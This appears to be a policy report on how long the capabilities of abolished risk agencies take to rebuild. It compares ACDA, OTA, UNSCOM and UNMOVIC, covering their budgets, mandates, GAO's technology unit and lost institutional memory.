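# Which capabilities of an abolished risk agency take longest to rebuild

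## The agencies compared and how they were closed

A risk agency is a public body whose main task is to assess one class of danger, reduce it, or verify limits on it. Governments have set up such agencies for nuclear arms, chemical and biological weapons, the side effects of new technology and, more recently, advanced AI. They also close them, and sometimes a later government wants the capabilities back. It then has to rebuild several separate ones: a budget and a legal mandate, the memory of past work, specialists with access to secret information, the trust of foreign governments, long runs of comparable measurements, and a place in the meetings where departments settle policy. These do not all disappear when the agency closes, and there is no reason to expect them to return at the same speed.

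Much of the evidence comes from four bodies that closed between 1995 and 2007. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) negotiated treaties and argued for arms control inside the US government. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised the US Congress. Two United Nations commissions, UNSCOM and then UNMOVIC, looked for banned weapons in Iraq. These bodies did different work, so they had different capabilities to lose. For example, OTA didn't need to maintain relations with foreign governments, and the UN inspectors took no part in any government's cabinet meetings.

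### The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

President Kennedy signed the law creating ACDA in September 1961. President Eisenhower had tried running arms control from the White House under the former governor Harold Stassen, who clashed badly with the State Department. Kennedy's advisers thought putting the work inside the State Department was a bad idea too. Graham (2008) told a Senate subcommittee in *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process* that the department's main job is to maintain good relations with other countries, and that arms control often gets in the way. Pressing Pakistan about nuclear weapons or accusing Russia of breaking a treaty makes trouble for the officials responsible for relations with those countries, and they usually win disputes within a single department. An ACDA director could take the same dispute to the President.

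Graham, a former general counsel of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), offers the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as the main example. In the 1960s the State Department wanted a shared nuclear force with the NATO allies. ACDA pressed for the treaty almost alone within the executive branch, and then led the American side in the negotiations.

ACDA did this with few people, 250 when it closed, according to Government Executive's *Federal agency disappears into the night*. Besides negotiating, its staff checked whether other countries kept their treaties, reported the findings to Congress, and ran the American arms control delegations abroad. Stephen Ledogar, the ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, recalled in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training that the delegation's whole budget came through ACDA.

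The State Department tried to absorb ACDA in 1993 and failed, partly because the Energy Department and the Defense Secretary's office took ACDA's side. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, Jesse Helms, the new chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to fold ACDA and two other independent foreign-affairs agencies into the State Department. ACDA's director, John Holum, fended this off in 1995, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans the production and possession of chemical weapons, changed the outcome. The Clinton administration needed the Senate's approval by early 1997 for the United States to join as an original party and help shape the inspection rules, and Helms could keep the treaty from reaching a vote.

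In December 1996 the White House told Holum that ACDA's independence had to end. Holum asked the agency's senior officials whether to "negotiate or fight", and they chose to negotiate. By April 1997 they had negotiated terms, including promises that the official who took over the work would have access to the President. Congress passed the necessary law in 1998, and the State Department absorbed ACDA on 1 April 1999.

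Holum told reporters the day before that the merger was happening "by consent", because Secretary of State Madeleine Albright had agreed to preserve what mattered about the agency; Disarmament Diplomacy's *Absorption of ACDA Into State Department* (1999) reproduces the briefing. In Graham's account, however, the agency's leaders had concluded that nobody in the White House or the rest of the executive branch would back them, so their consent seems to have covered only the terms of a merger that others had already decided on.

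### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created OTA in 1972 because it disliked depending on the executive branch for technical advice. Most proposals for new technology, and most of the experts who testified for them, came from executive agencies. Representative Chuck Mosher complained in the debate that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned".

By the count in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, OTA went on to produce about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, set its policies. Committee chairs could ask for studies, which laid out options without recommending one. The budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, after Congress had taken back $0.7 million of that last year's money. From 1985 onwards Congress capped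 the staff at 143. (Budget documents give figures as high as 210 for the early 1990s, but these probably include contractors, on whom OTA relied heavily.)

Critics complained that OTA was slow. Its studies could take 18 months or more, and Congress had sometimes voted by the time they were finished. Some Republicans also suspected OTA of bias, particularly after it published doubts about President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. But in 1995, when Congress was trying to shrink the government, opponents relied most on the argument that OTA duplicated work done elsewhere. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for Congress's own budget, praised OTA's professionals but said other congressional agencies could do the same work.

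A proposal to move most of OTA's money and analysts into the Congressional Research Service might have tested that theory. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the two bodies worked too differently and that a merger would damage the Research Service, and the proposal failed. Congress instead provided $3.6 million for an orderly closure, and funding stopped in February 1996. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so OTA still has legal functions, powers and a procedure for choosing a director, but it has no money or staff. Several attempts to revive it have failed.

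### The inspectorates for Iraq

The UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) through Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991, which set the cease-fire terms after the Gulf War. The resolution required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. UNSCOM was to find these weapons, see to their destruction and then monitor Iraq so that it did not acquire them again. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear part.

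UNSCOM was larger than its accounts suggest. According to the United Nations, it spent $25 million to $30 million a year in cash, while governments lent aircraft, equipment and experts worth roughly twice that. This implies a real cost of about $75 million to $90 million a year. In an earlier description, from 1997, the United Nations counted about 120 staff and some 45 aircrew, but more than 1,000 people from over 40 countries had by then served on inspection teams. Most of the experts therefore worked for other employers and went home after each mission.

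UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, the United States and Britain began air strikes, and Iraq ended its cooperation, according to the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Replaces UNSCOM; Paves Way for Inspections, Sanctions Relief*. For the next year UNSCOM still had an office in New York but could not carry out inspections in Iraq. Its chairman, Richard Butler, finished a two-year term in June 1999, and the UN appointed no successor. On 17 December 1999 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1284 by 11 votes to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining, replacing UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). China's delegate complained that UNSCOM had misled the Council and acted without its authority, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq* (1999). The resolution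 transferred all of UNSCOM's assets, liabilities and archives to UNMOVIC.

The UN itself employed UNMOVIC's staff, unlike those of its predecessor, according to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* (2002). This difference bears on the complaint about authority. Iraqi oil revenue paid for the commission. Its inspectors entered Iraq on 27 November 2002. By the end of February it had 202 staff in the country, 84 of them inspectors, and 75 professionals at headquarters, according to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). The UN withdrew the inspectors on 17 March 2003, just before the American-led invasion, and they never resumed work there.

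The commission then lasted four more years. The United States and Britain wanted to end it. Russia held that only the inspectors could certify Iraq's disarmament, and they could not do so without returning to Iraq. Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, judged that the Council left the mandate unchanged mainly because its members disagreed about how to end it.

Meanwhile the staff shrank. UN News' *Iraq*, a bulletin on UNMOVIC's fifteenth quarterly report, puts the core professional staff at 51. By June 2007 a team of 20 experts was studying satellite pictures in a Manhattan office building, on a budget of $10 million a year, according to the Washington Post's *U.N. Still Looking for Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2007). An article republished by Global Policy Forum reports that only two local employees remained in Iraq, where they looked after the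 office equipment. On 29 June 2007 the Security Council ended the mandate in Resolution 1762, by 14 votes to none with Russia abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors' Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007). Fourteen employees stayed on to sort the archive, according to the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Ends UNMOVIC*.

### Repeal, defunding, merger and hollowing out

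In this report, abolition means the end of an agency as a separate body. It can happen through repeal, which removes the agency's legal basis; defunding, which removes all its money but may leave the law in place; or a merger, which moves its functions, and usually its staff, into a larger department. The method affects what a later government has to replace.

| Body | How it ended | Mandate afterwards | Staff afterwards |
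|---|---|---|---|
| ACDA | Merger, 1 April 1999 | Moved to the State Department | Moved to the State Department |
| OTA | Defunding, 1995 | 1972 Act still in force | Lost their posts |
| UNSCOM | Replacement, 17 December 1999 | Passed to UNMOVIC | Many inspectors had been on loan from governments |
| UNMOVIC | Repeal, 29 June 2007 | Ended | 14 kept on for the archive |

An agency can also be hollowed out, meaning that it continues to exist in law while it loses staff, money or influence. This happened to ACDA at least twice. In 1973, after Senator Henry Jackson attacked the first agreements with the Soviet Union on limiting nuclear arms, the Nixon White House cut the agency's budget by 30 percent and reduced it to a research and staffing role. A new director, Fred Iklé, had effectively restored it by the mid-1970s.

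ACDA did not recover the second time. Ledogar remembers the best people leaving after the 1994 elections because they saw no future there. All four assistant directors had gone by early 1997, and the agency had no prospect of replacing them with Helms in charge of confirmations. Dean Rust, who had worked at ACDA for some 25 years and helped plan the merger, recalls that about 200 staff moved to the State Department and that none of them lost a job. His account is probably accurate, but it doesn't include the people who had left before the merger.

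The legal date of an abolition can be a poor guide to when an agency lost a capacity. UNMOVIC stopped on-site inspections in March 2003, more than four years before its mandate ended in June 2007. ACDA began losing senior people well before its abolition in 1999, and nobody seems to have measured that loss.

Graham argues that hollowing out an agency is much easier to reverse than abolishing it. While ACDA existed, a president who ignored it still left the structure in place for the next one, and Iklé could revive it. Once the State Department had absorbed the work, there was no separate agency to revive. This seems right, but OTA shows that a surviving legal structure only shortens the work of rebuilding for someone who already wants to rebuild. OTA's has been available since 1996 to any Congress willing to fund it, and none had done so by April 2020, when the Congressional Research Service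 updated its history of the agency.

### Measuring the gap

The gap is the whole time for which a capacity is missing. It has two parts:

gap = political wait + reconstruction time

The political wait runs from the loss of a capacity until someone with authority decides to restore it and funds the work. Reconstruction time runs from that decision until the capacity works as well as it did before. OTA's political wait has lasted decades. Reconstruction never started, so nobody knows how long it would take.

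The gap in the Iraq inspections includes both a political wait and a period of reconstruction, though the line between them is blurry. On-site inspection stopped in December 1998 and resumed in late November 2002, about 47 months later. The Security Council decided to restore it after 12 months, but Iraq refused to let inspectors in until September 2002. Once Iraq agreed, the first team arrived in less than three months. Most of the 35 months after the Council's decision therefore count as political wait rather than reconstruction, because the inspected government holds part of the authority to restart inspections.

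"Less than three months" understates the reconstruction time. UNMOVIC had already done much of the rebuilding during the delay, when it hired staff and ran training courses. The work also continued after the first inspection. Three months after its return, UNMOVIC was still planning its second field office in Iraq, and its monitoring cameras were in Cyprus awaiting shipment.

How long rebuilding takes depends on which steps have to wait for others. A government that wants to restore a team that works with secret information needs a law, then money, then senior posts, then recruits, then security clearances for the recruits, then training. Each step has to wait for the one before, so the delays add up. Resolution 1284, for example, gave the Secretary-General 30 days to appoint a chairman, who then had 45 days to submit a plan for staffing and structure, so it could take up to 75 days before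 the Council had a plan to approve. The commission's work programme was due 60 days after UNMOVIC and the IAEA had both started work in Iraq, so the 60 days could not begin for almost three years.

The time needed to rebuild an agency is the length of the longest chain of steps that depend on one another, so shortening a step outside that chain does not help. In a hypothetical case, legislation takes 12 months, funding 6, senior appointments 3, hiring 6, clearances 9 and training 12. Done one after another, these steps take 48 months. If recruits train on unclassified material while they wait for clearance, clearances and training together take 12 months instead of 21, and the total falls to 39. Cutting clearances from 9 months to 3 would then save no time, because training would still take 12.

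The sum treats the wait and the reconstruction as separate, but a long wait can make the reconstruction longer. Many of UNMOVIC's top inspectors left after the invasion for government posts or other UN jobs, and in 2007 some of those who remained were looking for work elsewhere. More of them would have been available if the decision to resume had come in 2004 rather than 2007. The strength of this effect depends on the capacity, because a statute does not deteriorate with age the way a roster of experts does.

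### Abolition and lost interest

The sample is only four bodies, and two of them overlap, since UNMOVIC inherited UNSCOM's task and files. All four closed after the Cold War, within about twelve years of one another. The sample also isn't random, because people write about agencies that somebody missed, such as ACDA and OTA, and write little about those that nobody wanted back.

Governments tend to close an agency when they have already lost interest in its mission. If the work then declines, it is hard to tell whether the closure or the lost interest caused it. American arms control after 1999 is a clear example. Under President George W. Bush, the United States rejected the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, abandoned the second Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and did not pursue ratification of the nuclear test ban. In 2005 the State Department merged its arms control bureau with its non-proliferation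 bureau. The loss of ACDA probably does not explain all of this, because a president opposed to those treaties could have overruled an independent ACDA or appointed a director who also opposed them.

That second possibility had already happened. During the Reagan years, ACDA's leaders were as often opponents of arms control as advocates of it, according to Spurgeon Keeny, a former deputy director of the agency, in the Arms Control Association's *In Memoriam*. Keeny's editorial laments the loss of ACDA but concedes that the agency's success had always depended on the President's interest. Rust prefers an independent agency, but ranks the administration's policies and the director's ability to work with the Secretary of State as more important than where the office sits. Both spent years at ACDA and had reason to defend its independence, which makes their concessions fairly persuasive.

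Some evidence points the other way. In 1997 Keeny predicted that the arrangement inside the State Department "cannot long endure", because the department would control the budget and the careers of everyone involved. The 2005 reorganisation matched his prediction, although a loss of interest would have produced the same result. The contrast with 1973 is more useful. ACDA lost much of its money and influence then, but it remained a separate agency and recovered within a few years. After 2001 the arms control function lost influence again, this time inside a larger department, and by 2008 Graham was asking Congress for a new law to restore it. But this is only one pair of episodes, and the nuclear arms race gave presidents a stronger reason to restore ACDA in the 1970s than they had after the Cold War.

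Fading interest also does not fully explain the bargain of 1997. The Clinton administration gave up its arms control agency to obtain an arms control treaty. It still cared about the mission, but judged that losing the agency would do less harm than losing the treaty.

Changes in policy are weak evidence about the effects of abolition. A president's decision not to pursue a treaty mainly shows what the president wanted. Better evidence comes from cases where someone with authority wanted a capacity back but could not have it quickly, because the people had left or the measurements had stopped. Of the four cases, UNSCOM's replacement comes closest to this. The Council's members disagreed about methods and sanctions, but none voted against resuming inspections. UNSCOM's closure also caused unusually little disruption, because the same resolution created its successor, UNMOVIC, which took over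 the archives directly. Where an agency closes with no successor, its capacities will probably take longer to return than they did under UNMOVIC.

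## Budgets, offices and legal mandates

A government can restore a budget, a legal mandate or a named office simply by deciding to, without first finding rare specialists or persuading a foreign government. These formal parts of an agency should therefore come back sooner than the rest. Where someone with authority wanted them back, they mostly returned within months or a few years. OTA fits this pattern poorly, because it has stayed shut for more than thirty years even though its legal basis needed no repair.

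### ACDA's budget and the verification bureau

ACDA recovered fairly quickly from the 30 percent budget cut of 1973, apparently in about two or three years. Graham dates the recovery only to the mid-1970s and gives no budget or staff figures for it.

As director, Fred Iklé restored ACDA without needing a new law. The 1961 Act was still in force, the director's post still existed, and the agency still had 70 percent of its budget. Graham recalls that Congress regarded the agency as its own creation and defended it for many years, though that support had weakened by 1993.

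A separate verification bureau also returned quickly after the 1999 merger. For 16 years, ACDA had kept such a bureau for its verification staff, who judge whether other countries are keeping their treaties. In the 1997 negotiations, it could not get the State Department to accept one and settled for an office attached to the new Under Secretary for arms control. But in 2000 Congress created a Bureau of Verification and Compliance by statute, according to Golan-Vilella in *State Dept. Restructures Arms Control Bureaus*.

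This was easier than it sounds, because the verification staff had already moved to the State Department with everyone else and the law promoted an existing office. If they had scattered, the same law would have created a bureau with no staff. The Senate also had a use for the bureau, since it votes on treaties and needs someone to tell it whether the other side could cheat. When the State Department proposed in 2010 to combine verification with arms control policy, Senator Richard Lugar objected that the Senate needed a "wall of separation" between the officials who negotiate agreements and those who verify them.

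The statute may also have given the bureau some protection. When the State Department merged its arms control and non-proliferation bureaus in 2005, the verification bureau stayed separate and gained work. But an administration that disliked negotiating treaties might have kept a bureau for catching violations anyway, so the law probably wasn't the only reason it survived.

In 2010 the State Department restored "arms control" to the name of one of its bureaus. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton announced the reorganisation in February, Congress had 15 days in August to review it, and the renamed Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance was in place by October. Fewer than 35 of the about 325 employees in the two bureaus concerned moved. Eight months is a fair estimate of how long a department needs to reorganise itself when its head wants to and it already employs the staff.

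### UNMOVIC's calendar

UNMOVIC is a harder test because the Security Council had to set up and staff a new organisation. The 35 months between Resolution 1284 and the first inspection divide into three parts.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing to inspect on a small scale | 17 December 1999 to 31 August 2000 | 8.5 months |
| Waiting for Iraq to agree | 31 August 2000 to 16 September 2002 | 24.5 months |
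| Arranging the return | 16 September to 27 November 2002 | 2.5 months |

The UN Security Council needed only one vote to give UNMOVIC its mandate. Funding was not an obstacle either, because Iraqi oil revenue paid for the commission and no parliament had to approve a budget. The Council accepted a plan for the organisation on 13 April 2000, just under four months after the resolution. The first training course ran from 11 July to 10 August with 44 trainees, and by the end of August the commission had 42 professional staff, according to UNMOVIC's *Second quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2000). The commission was short of office space in New York and was still negotiating for a field office in Bahrain.

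People disagreed at the time about whether this made UNMOVIC ready. Hans Blix, the chairman, had drafted a report saying that UNMOVIC was "now in a position to start activities in Iraq". The American, Russian, Chinese and French members of his advisory board persuaded him to write instead that it "could plan and commence" preparatory work, according to the Arms Control Association's *UNMOVIC Releases Modified Readiness Report*. On 31 August UNMOVIC nevertheless declared that it could send a team at once and carry out some inspections. Around the same time an American official said the inspectors had more work to do, and more than half of the newly trained inspectors went home, the broadcaster RFE/RL (2000) reported.

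The objection looks mainly diplomatic. The board members apparently feared that a claim of readiness would force a divided Council to confront Iraq before it wanted to. So 8.5 months is a reasonable estimate of the time needed to build a small working inspectorate, although this one was never tested at that size.

Iraq then kept the inspectors out for another two years. Its deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had announced on 23 August 2000 that Iraq would receive nobody connected with the resolution. The Council was offering to suspend sanctions in return for cooperation, but it had not clearly defined cooperation, and Iraq had no assurance that the sanctions would end permanently. Iraq apparently hoped that the sanctions would erode without much effort on its part, according to *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, a chapter of the British inquiry into the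 Iraq war.

UNMOVIC used the delay to build up its staff. By November 2002 it had 73 professional staff at headquarters and 267 trained experts on its roster, and it had just finished its sixth basic training course, according to its *Eleventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002). The inspectorate that went to Iraq was therefore much larger than the one Blix could have sent in 2000. Reaching that size took between 8.5 and 35 months of actual work. The range can't be narrowed because Iraq's refusal to admit inspectors meant nobody was in a hurry.

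The last stage was quick. Iraq announced on 16 September 2002 that inspectors could return. Diplomats spent the next 53 days on practical arrangements and on Resolution 1441, which strengthened the inspectors' powers and gave them 45 days to resume work. An advance team of about 30 people reached Baghdad on 18 November and began restoring UNSCOM's old premises in the Canal Hotel. The first inspection took place nine days later, 19 days after the resolution was adopted.

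### Thirty years of attempts to reopen OTA

In principle, OTA should be easier to restart than UNMOVIC was. Its 1972 Act is still law, so Congress may need only to appropriate money. According to the Congressional Research Service, congressional leaders would then appoint the twelve members of the board, the board would choose a director, and the director would hire analysts and find offices and equipment. The law that closed OTA referred to its "abolition", so Congress might also want to state that it intends the 1972 Act to apply again. None of these steps is difficult, and members of Congress have been proposing to restart OTA since 2001.

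| Year | Proposal | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Bill by Representative Rush Holt, 87 cosponsors | $20 million a year | Died in committee |
| 2003 | Holt's second bill, 65 cosponsors | $20 million a year | Died in committee |
| 2007 | Part of an energy bill by Senator Chuck Hagel | $25 million a year | Died in committee |
| 2011 to 2018 | Five amendments to spending bills, by Holt and then Representative Mark Takano | $2.5 million in each of the first four | House rejected all five |
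| 2019 | House spending bill for fiscal 2020 | $6.0 million | Passed the House, absent from the final law |
| 2025 | Letter from 34 representatives | $6 million | OTA stayed closed |
| 2026 | Bill for a Congressional Office of Technology | Not applicable | Introduced 29 October |

Cost doesn't explain Congress's failure to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). By 2011 the sponsors were asking for only about an eighth of OTA's last budget, to be taken from funds for the Capitol's buildings. The House still voted against funding it in 2016, by 223 to 179.

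Holt, a physicist, gave a better explanation at the start, when he conceded in Physics Today's *Legislation to Revive OTA Focuses on Science Advice to Congress* (2001) that "Congress doesn't reverse itself." The 2001 bill was 17 lines long and did little more than rename the old Act and add money. Colleagues pressed Holt to change it so that members who had voted to close OTA could support it without appearing to have changed their minds. Before the closure, funding OTA had been a routine annual budget decision, but reviving it raised the question of whether the 1995 vote had been a mistake.

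Old grievances against OTA also persisted. According to a Washington Monthly article on OTA's successor, Representative Bill Posey accused OTA in the 2019 debates of having endangered national security by revealing sensitive information in its study of President Reagan's missile shield, which was then more than three decades old. The House still approved the $6.0 million that year, the closest OTA has come to reopening, but the final spending law, enacted in December 2019, left it out.

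*Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress* (Duffany, 2025) reports that a coalition led by Takano made the 2025 request. Takano and four colleagues, including the Republican Jay Obernolte, then introduced the latest bill, announced in U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). It would name the revived body the Congressional Office of Technology, as Takano had already proposed in a 2019 bill. The 2019 bill also tried to answer OTA's critics. It would have let any member ask for a study, allowed staff to give quick briefings without the board's approval, and required the office to coordinate with other congressional agencies. A new name might help members who don't want to be seen reversing themselves. The latest bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

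### The substitute at the Government Accountability Office

While these bills failed, Congress was slowly rebuilding part of OTA's capacity at its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In 2001 it told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial technology assessment. GAO chose biometric identification at the border and published the result in November 2002.

Progress after that was slow. The House rejected an amendment for fiscal 2005 that would have given GAO $30 million for a technology assessment centre, and steady funding began only in fiscal 2008, at $2.5 million. GAO published 16 assessments from 2002 to 2019, with none from 2006 to 2009 or from 2012 to 2014. OTA's total of about 750 documents includes many short papers, so the two totals aren't directly comparable, but GAO plainly worked on a much smaller scale.

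At a hearing in April 2018, Senator Orrin Hatch asked how Facebook made money without charging its users, and Mark Zuckerberg replied, "Senator, we run ads." Washington Monthly credits the ridicule that followed with pushing Congress to act. Later that year Congress told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to plan a more prominent science office, and in January 2019 GAO announced a unit called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. The unit had 49 staff and planned to grow to as many as 140. By 2023 it had 150, about as many as the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had in 1994.

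The best available estimate of how long it takes to restore a technology assessment staff comes from the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), whose work the Government Accountability Office (GAO) later took up. Political support for rebuilding took about 23 years to return, from 1995 to 2018, and rebuilding the headcount took four or five. These figures may overstate how much was rebuilt in that time. GAO started with 49 people rather than none, and some of its 150 staff audit weapons programmes and other federal projects, which OTA's analysts did not do. Former OTA staff also say that several of the office's working methods are still missing.

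Still, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists 44 GAO technology assessments since 2019, including unfinished ones. Brown, the acting head of GAO, was asking the Senate for 5.9 percent more money. Even with that increase, GAO as a whole expected to have 10.2 percent fewer staff in fiscal 2027 than at the end of fiscal 2024, because its budget had been flat while its costs rose.

In June 2025 a House subcommittee voted 6 to 4 to give GAO $415.4 million, close to half its existing budget, according to Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill*. Democrats called the cut retaliation for GAO's findings that President Trump had illegally withheld funds. Duffany reports that GAO officials feared in particular for technology assessment, which might have ended altogether. Congress eventually kept GAO's appropriation at the previous year's $811.9 million.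 Any small unit inside a larger agency risks being cut because of a dispute about something else, as technology assessment nearly was.

The unit's legal position is also weaker than its size suggests. Congress created it through instructions attached to spending bills, and no law requires GAO to have one. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026*, a proposal that still needs sponsors, would write the unit into law for ten years and provide $13.4 million a year. Unlike GAO's unit, OTA still has a statute, but it has no staff. Staff matter more from day to day because only they can produce assessments, but a statute would matter more in a year like 2025.

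### Whether OTA duplicated other bodies

Congress closed OTA on the argument that other bodies could do its work. Senators were already making that argument in 1979, and in 1995 the House Appropriations Committee named the Congressional Research Service, GAO, the National Academy of Sciences and the universities as alternatives. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed "auditors and accountants, not scientists", and that the Research Service was busy answering members' questions. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, later added that the National Academies usually recommend a course of action, whereas members often want to see the options and choose for themselves.

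Events after 1995 mostly support the reply. Congressional requests for National Academies studies rose from an average of about 22 per two-year Congress to 59 in 1997 and 1998, then fell back to the average by 2001 and 2002. Those studies were no faster than OTA's, taking 18 months on average, often after six to nine months of contracting. The Research Service broke up most of its science division in 1999 and spread the analysts among other teams. Its managers thought this improved the work, but Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, called it a serious dilution. GAO had not yet published its first assessment.

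The same numbers may also mean that Congress didn't badly miss OTA's reports, since it could have gone on ordering studies from the National Academies and didn't. The Congressional Research Service suggests that demand may have fallen, that the reports may not have suited members' needs, or that money may have been short. The critics may therefore have been partly right that Congress could live without OTA, though they may have been wrong that others were doing its work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) treats weak demand from Congress as the main problem for a new OTA, which would last only if members brought it their questions early and kept coming back.

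The argument that OTA would duplicate work done elsewhere is also stronger now than it was in 1995, because GAO has 150 people in the field. Congress commissioned the National Academy of Public Administration to study its need for scientific advice, but in 2019 the academy did not evaluate reopening OTA, reasoning that Congress had spent almost two decades building up GAO instead. Zach Graves, who had pressed for better technical advice to Congress, told Washington Monthly that Congress had taken "the path of least resistance". Because a partial substitute meets some of the need, it takes longer to win political support for restoring the original agency.

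### Weakened and abolished agencies

These cases support a narrower version of Graham's claim that a weakened agency can recover but an abolished one hardly can. Some abolished bodies have come back. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM within a year of the inspectors' departure. Congress stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small body that advises federal agencies on their procedures, in the same year it stopped funding OTA. It reopened the Conference 14 years later, in 2009, with $1.5 million, and could have used the same means to reopen OTA. Agency procedures are probably less contentious than missile defence, which may partly explain why Congress revived only the Conference.

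Abolishing an agency seems to prolong the wait for political support much more than the rebuilding itself. ACDA in 1973 and OTA after 1995 both had a valid statute, so the law can't explain why their fates differed. ACDA also had a director who could ask for more money and staff who could show how they would use it, while OTA had no one. OTA's revival has depended on a few members of Congress, first Holt and then Takano, who had many other responsibilities. Even before it closed, OTA was close to senior committee members but had few ties to the rank and file, and it lost its protectors when control of Congress changed in 1995.

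The budget process also makes an abolished agency harder to restore than one whose budget was cut, because Congress usually starts from what an agency received the year before. After its cut, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) started from 70 percent of its old budget, and a friendly White House could ask for an increase. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) has started from zero every year since 1996, so its supporters have had to take the whole amount from other accounts.

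ACDA's work was also more urgent than OTA's. The United States was negotiating with the Soviet Union over nuclear arms, and a president who wanted agreements needed people to prepare them. Congress can pass a law about technology without an assessment, and often did so even while OTA existed. Because of this difference in demand, ACDA might have come back sooner even if the White House had closed it completely in 1973, so the comparison cannot show how much of its recovery came from keeping the agency open.

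A failed 1995 amendment by Representative Amo Houghton would have moved OTA's work into the Congressional Research Service, an outcome between a cut and a closure. It would have reduced OTA's budget by 32 percent, from $22 million to $15 million, and removed 50 of its 190 jobs. The budget cut was almost the same as the one ACDA survived in 1973. OTA would have lost its independence, as ACDA did in 1999, but about 140 people would have kept their jobs. GAO's technology unit did not reach that number until more than twenty years later.

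## Institutional memory

The State Department could reorganise its arms control bureaus in eight months because it already employed people who knew the work. A successor that starts with only a law and a budget also has to recover institutional memory, the old agency's knowledge of its past work. An agency keeps that memory in its records, routines and people, and it decays differently in each.

Records such as treaty drafts and inspection reports can last for decades in storage with little damage. They lose their value when nobody can find the right page or has permission to read it. Routines are an agency's usual ways of doing a job, such as picking outside reviewers for a study. They last only while people keep following them, and a manual captures only part of them. The rest is in people's heads. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people pass on by working together but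 have not fully written down. An agency loses this knowledge when the people who have it leave, unless they have already taught someone else.

### ACDA's file of negotiations

Fourteen years after the merger, ACDA's last director, Holum, saw a good case for recreating the agency as it had been. But he warned in *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again* that this would mean rebuilding things that "likely are irretrievable". One of them was the general counsel's office, whose lawyers kept an exhaustive record of arms control negotiations and knew the terms of every agreement in detail.

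ACDA's work moved to the State Department, whose historians have since published many internal documents from the negotiations and disputes of the period. A new agency would struggle more to replace a single file that lawyers had organised for their own use, and the lawyers who knew which of its many drafts mattered. Nobody has tried, so "likely" is only the judgement of someone who knew the office well.

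Holum had a reason to stress the loss, because Holum was arguing for a more independent arms control agency. But Holum had negotiated the merger with high hopes and was now conceding that it had failed, which makes the judgement more credible. Part of the evidence came from *Organizing for Arms Control* (Ratz, 2013), a paper based on case studies and interviews. Ratz concluded that the merger had weakened the government's analysis and decisions on arms control, but was more cautious about institutional memory. The passage Holum quotes says only that the State Department "risks losing" much of that memory as diplomats replace technical experts.

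### The 1985 dispute over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

A dispute in October 1985 shows why a government might need such a file at short notice. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The two sides also added a note, Agreed Statement D, about future defences "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. By 1985 President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was researching such defences, some of them for use in space.

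Until then, American officials had told Congress and the allies that Article V covered the new technologies too. On 6 October the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed their development and testing and banned only their deployment. People came to call the old reading "narrow" and the new one "broad", but "restrictive" and "permissive" are harder to confuse.

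The text alone did not settle the question. Agreed Statement D referred to systems that might be "created" in the future, and both governments accepted that creating a system could include developing and testing it. One group of lawyers thought the treaty as a whole limited this permission to fixed, land-based systems, while another thought neither the wording nor the negotiating record supported that limit. The day after the broadcast, Nitze set out both positions for McFarlane in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* and called the legal issue ambiguous.

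Paul Nitze had been on the delegation that negotiated the treaty. By his account of the record, the United States had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems, but the Soviet Union had resisted and reluctantly accepted a limit on deployment only. The Soviets had never agreed to be bound by anything beyond the articles and the understandings they had accepted in writing. This helped the permissive side, since a treaty can hardly bind one party to a ban that the other refused to accept for itself.

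Nitze also thought that reading the treaty so literally would weaken the American case against the Soviet Union, which the United States was accusing of breaking the treaty with a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Another note, Agreed Statement F, allowed large radars for tracking objects in space, and read alone it seemed to permit the Soviet radar. The American accusation depended on reading that note in light of the whole treaty. If the United States read sentences in isolation when this suited its own programme, the Soviet Union could do the same to defend its radar. A lawyer who had looked up only the clause about lasers would probably have missed the connection.

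According to the Office of the Historian's *SDI and Strategic Modernization*, Reagan issued a directive on the treaty and the missile defence programme on 11 October, five days after the broadcast. An office that first had to find and read thirteen-year-old cables could not have contributed much in that time.

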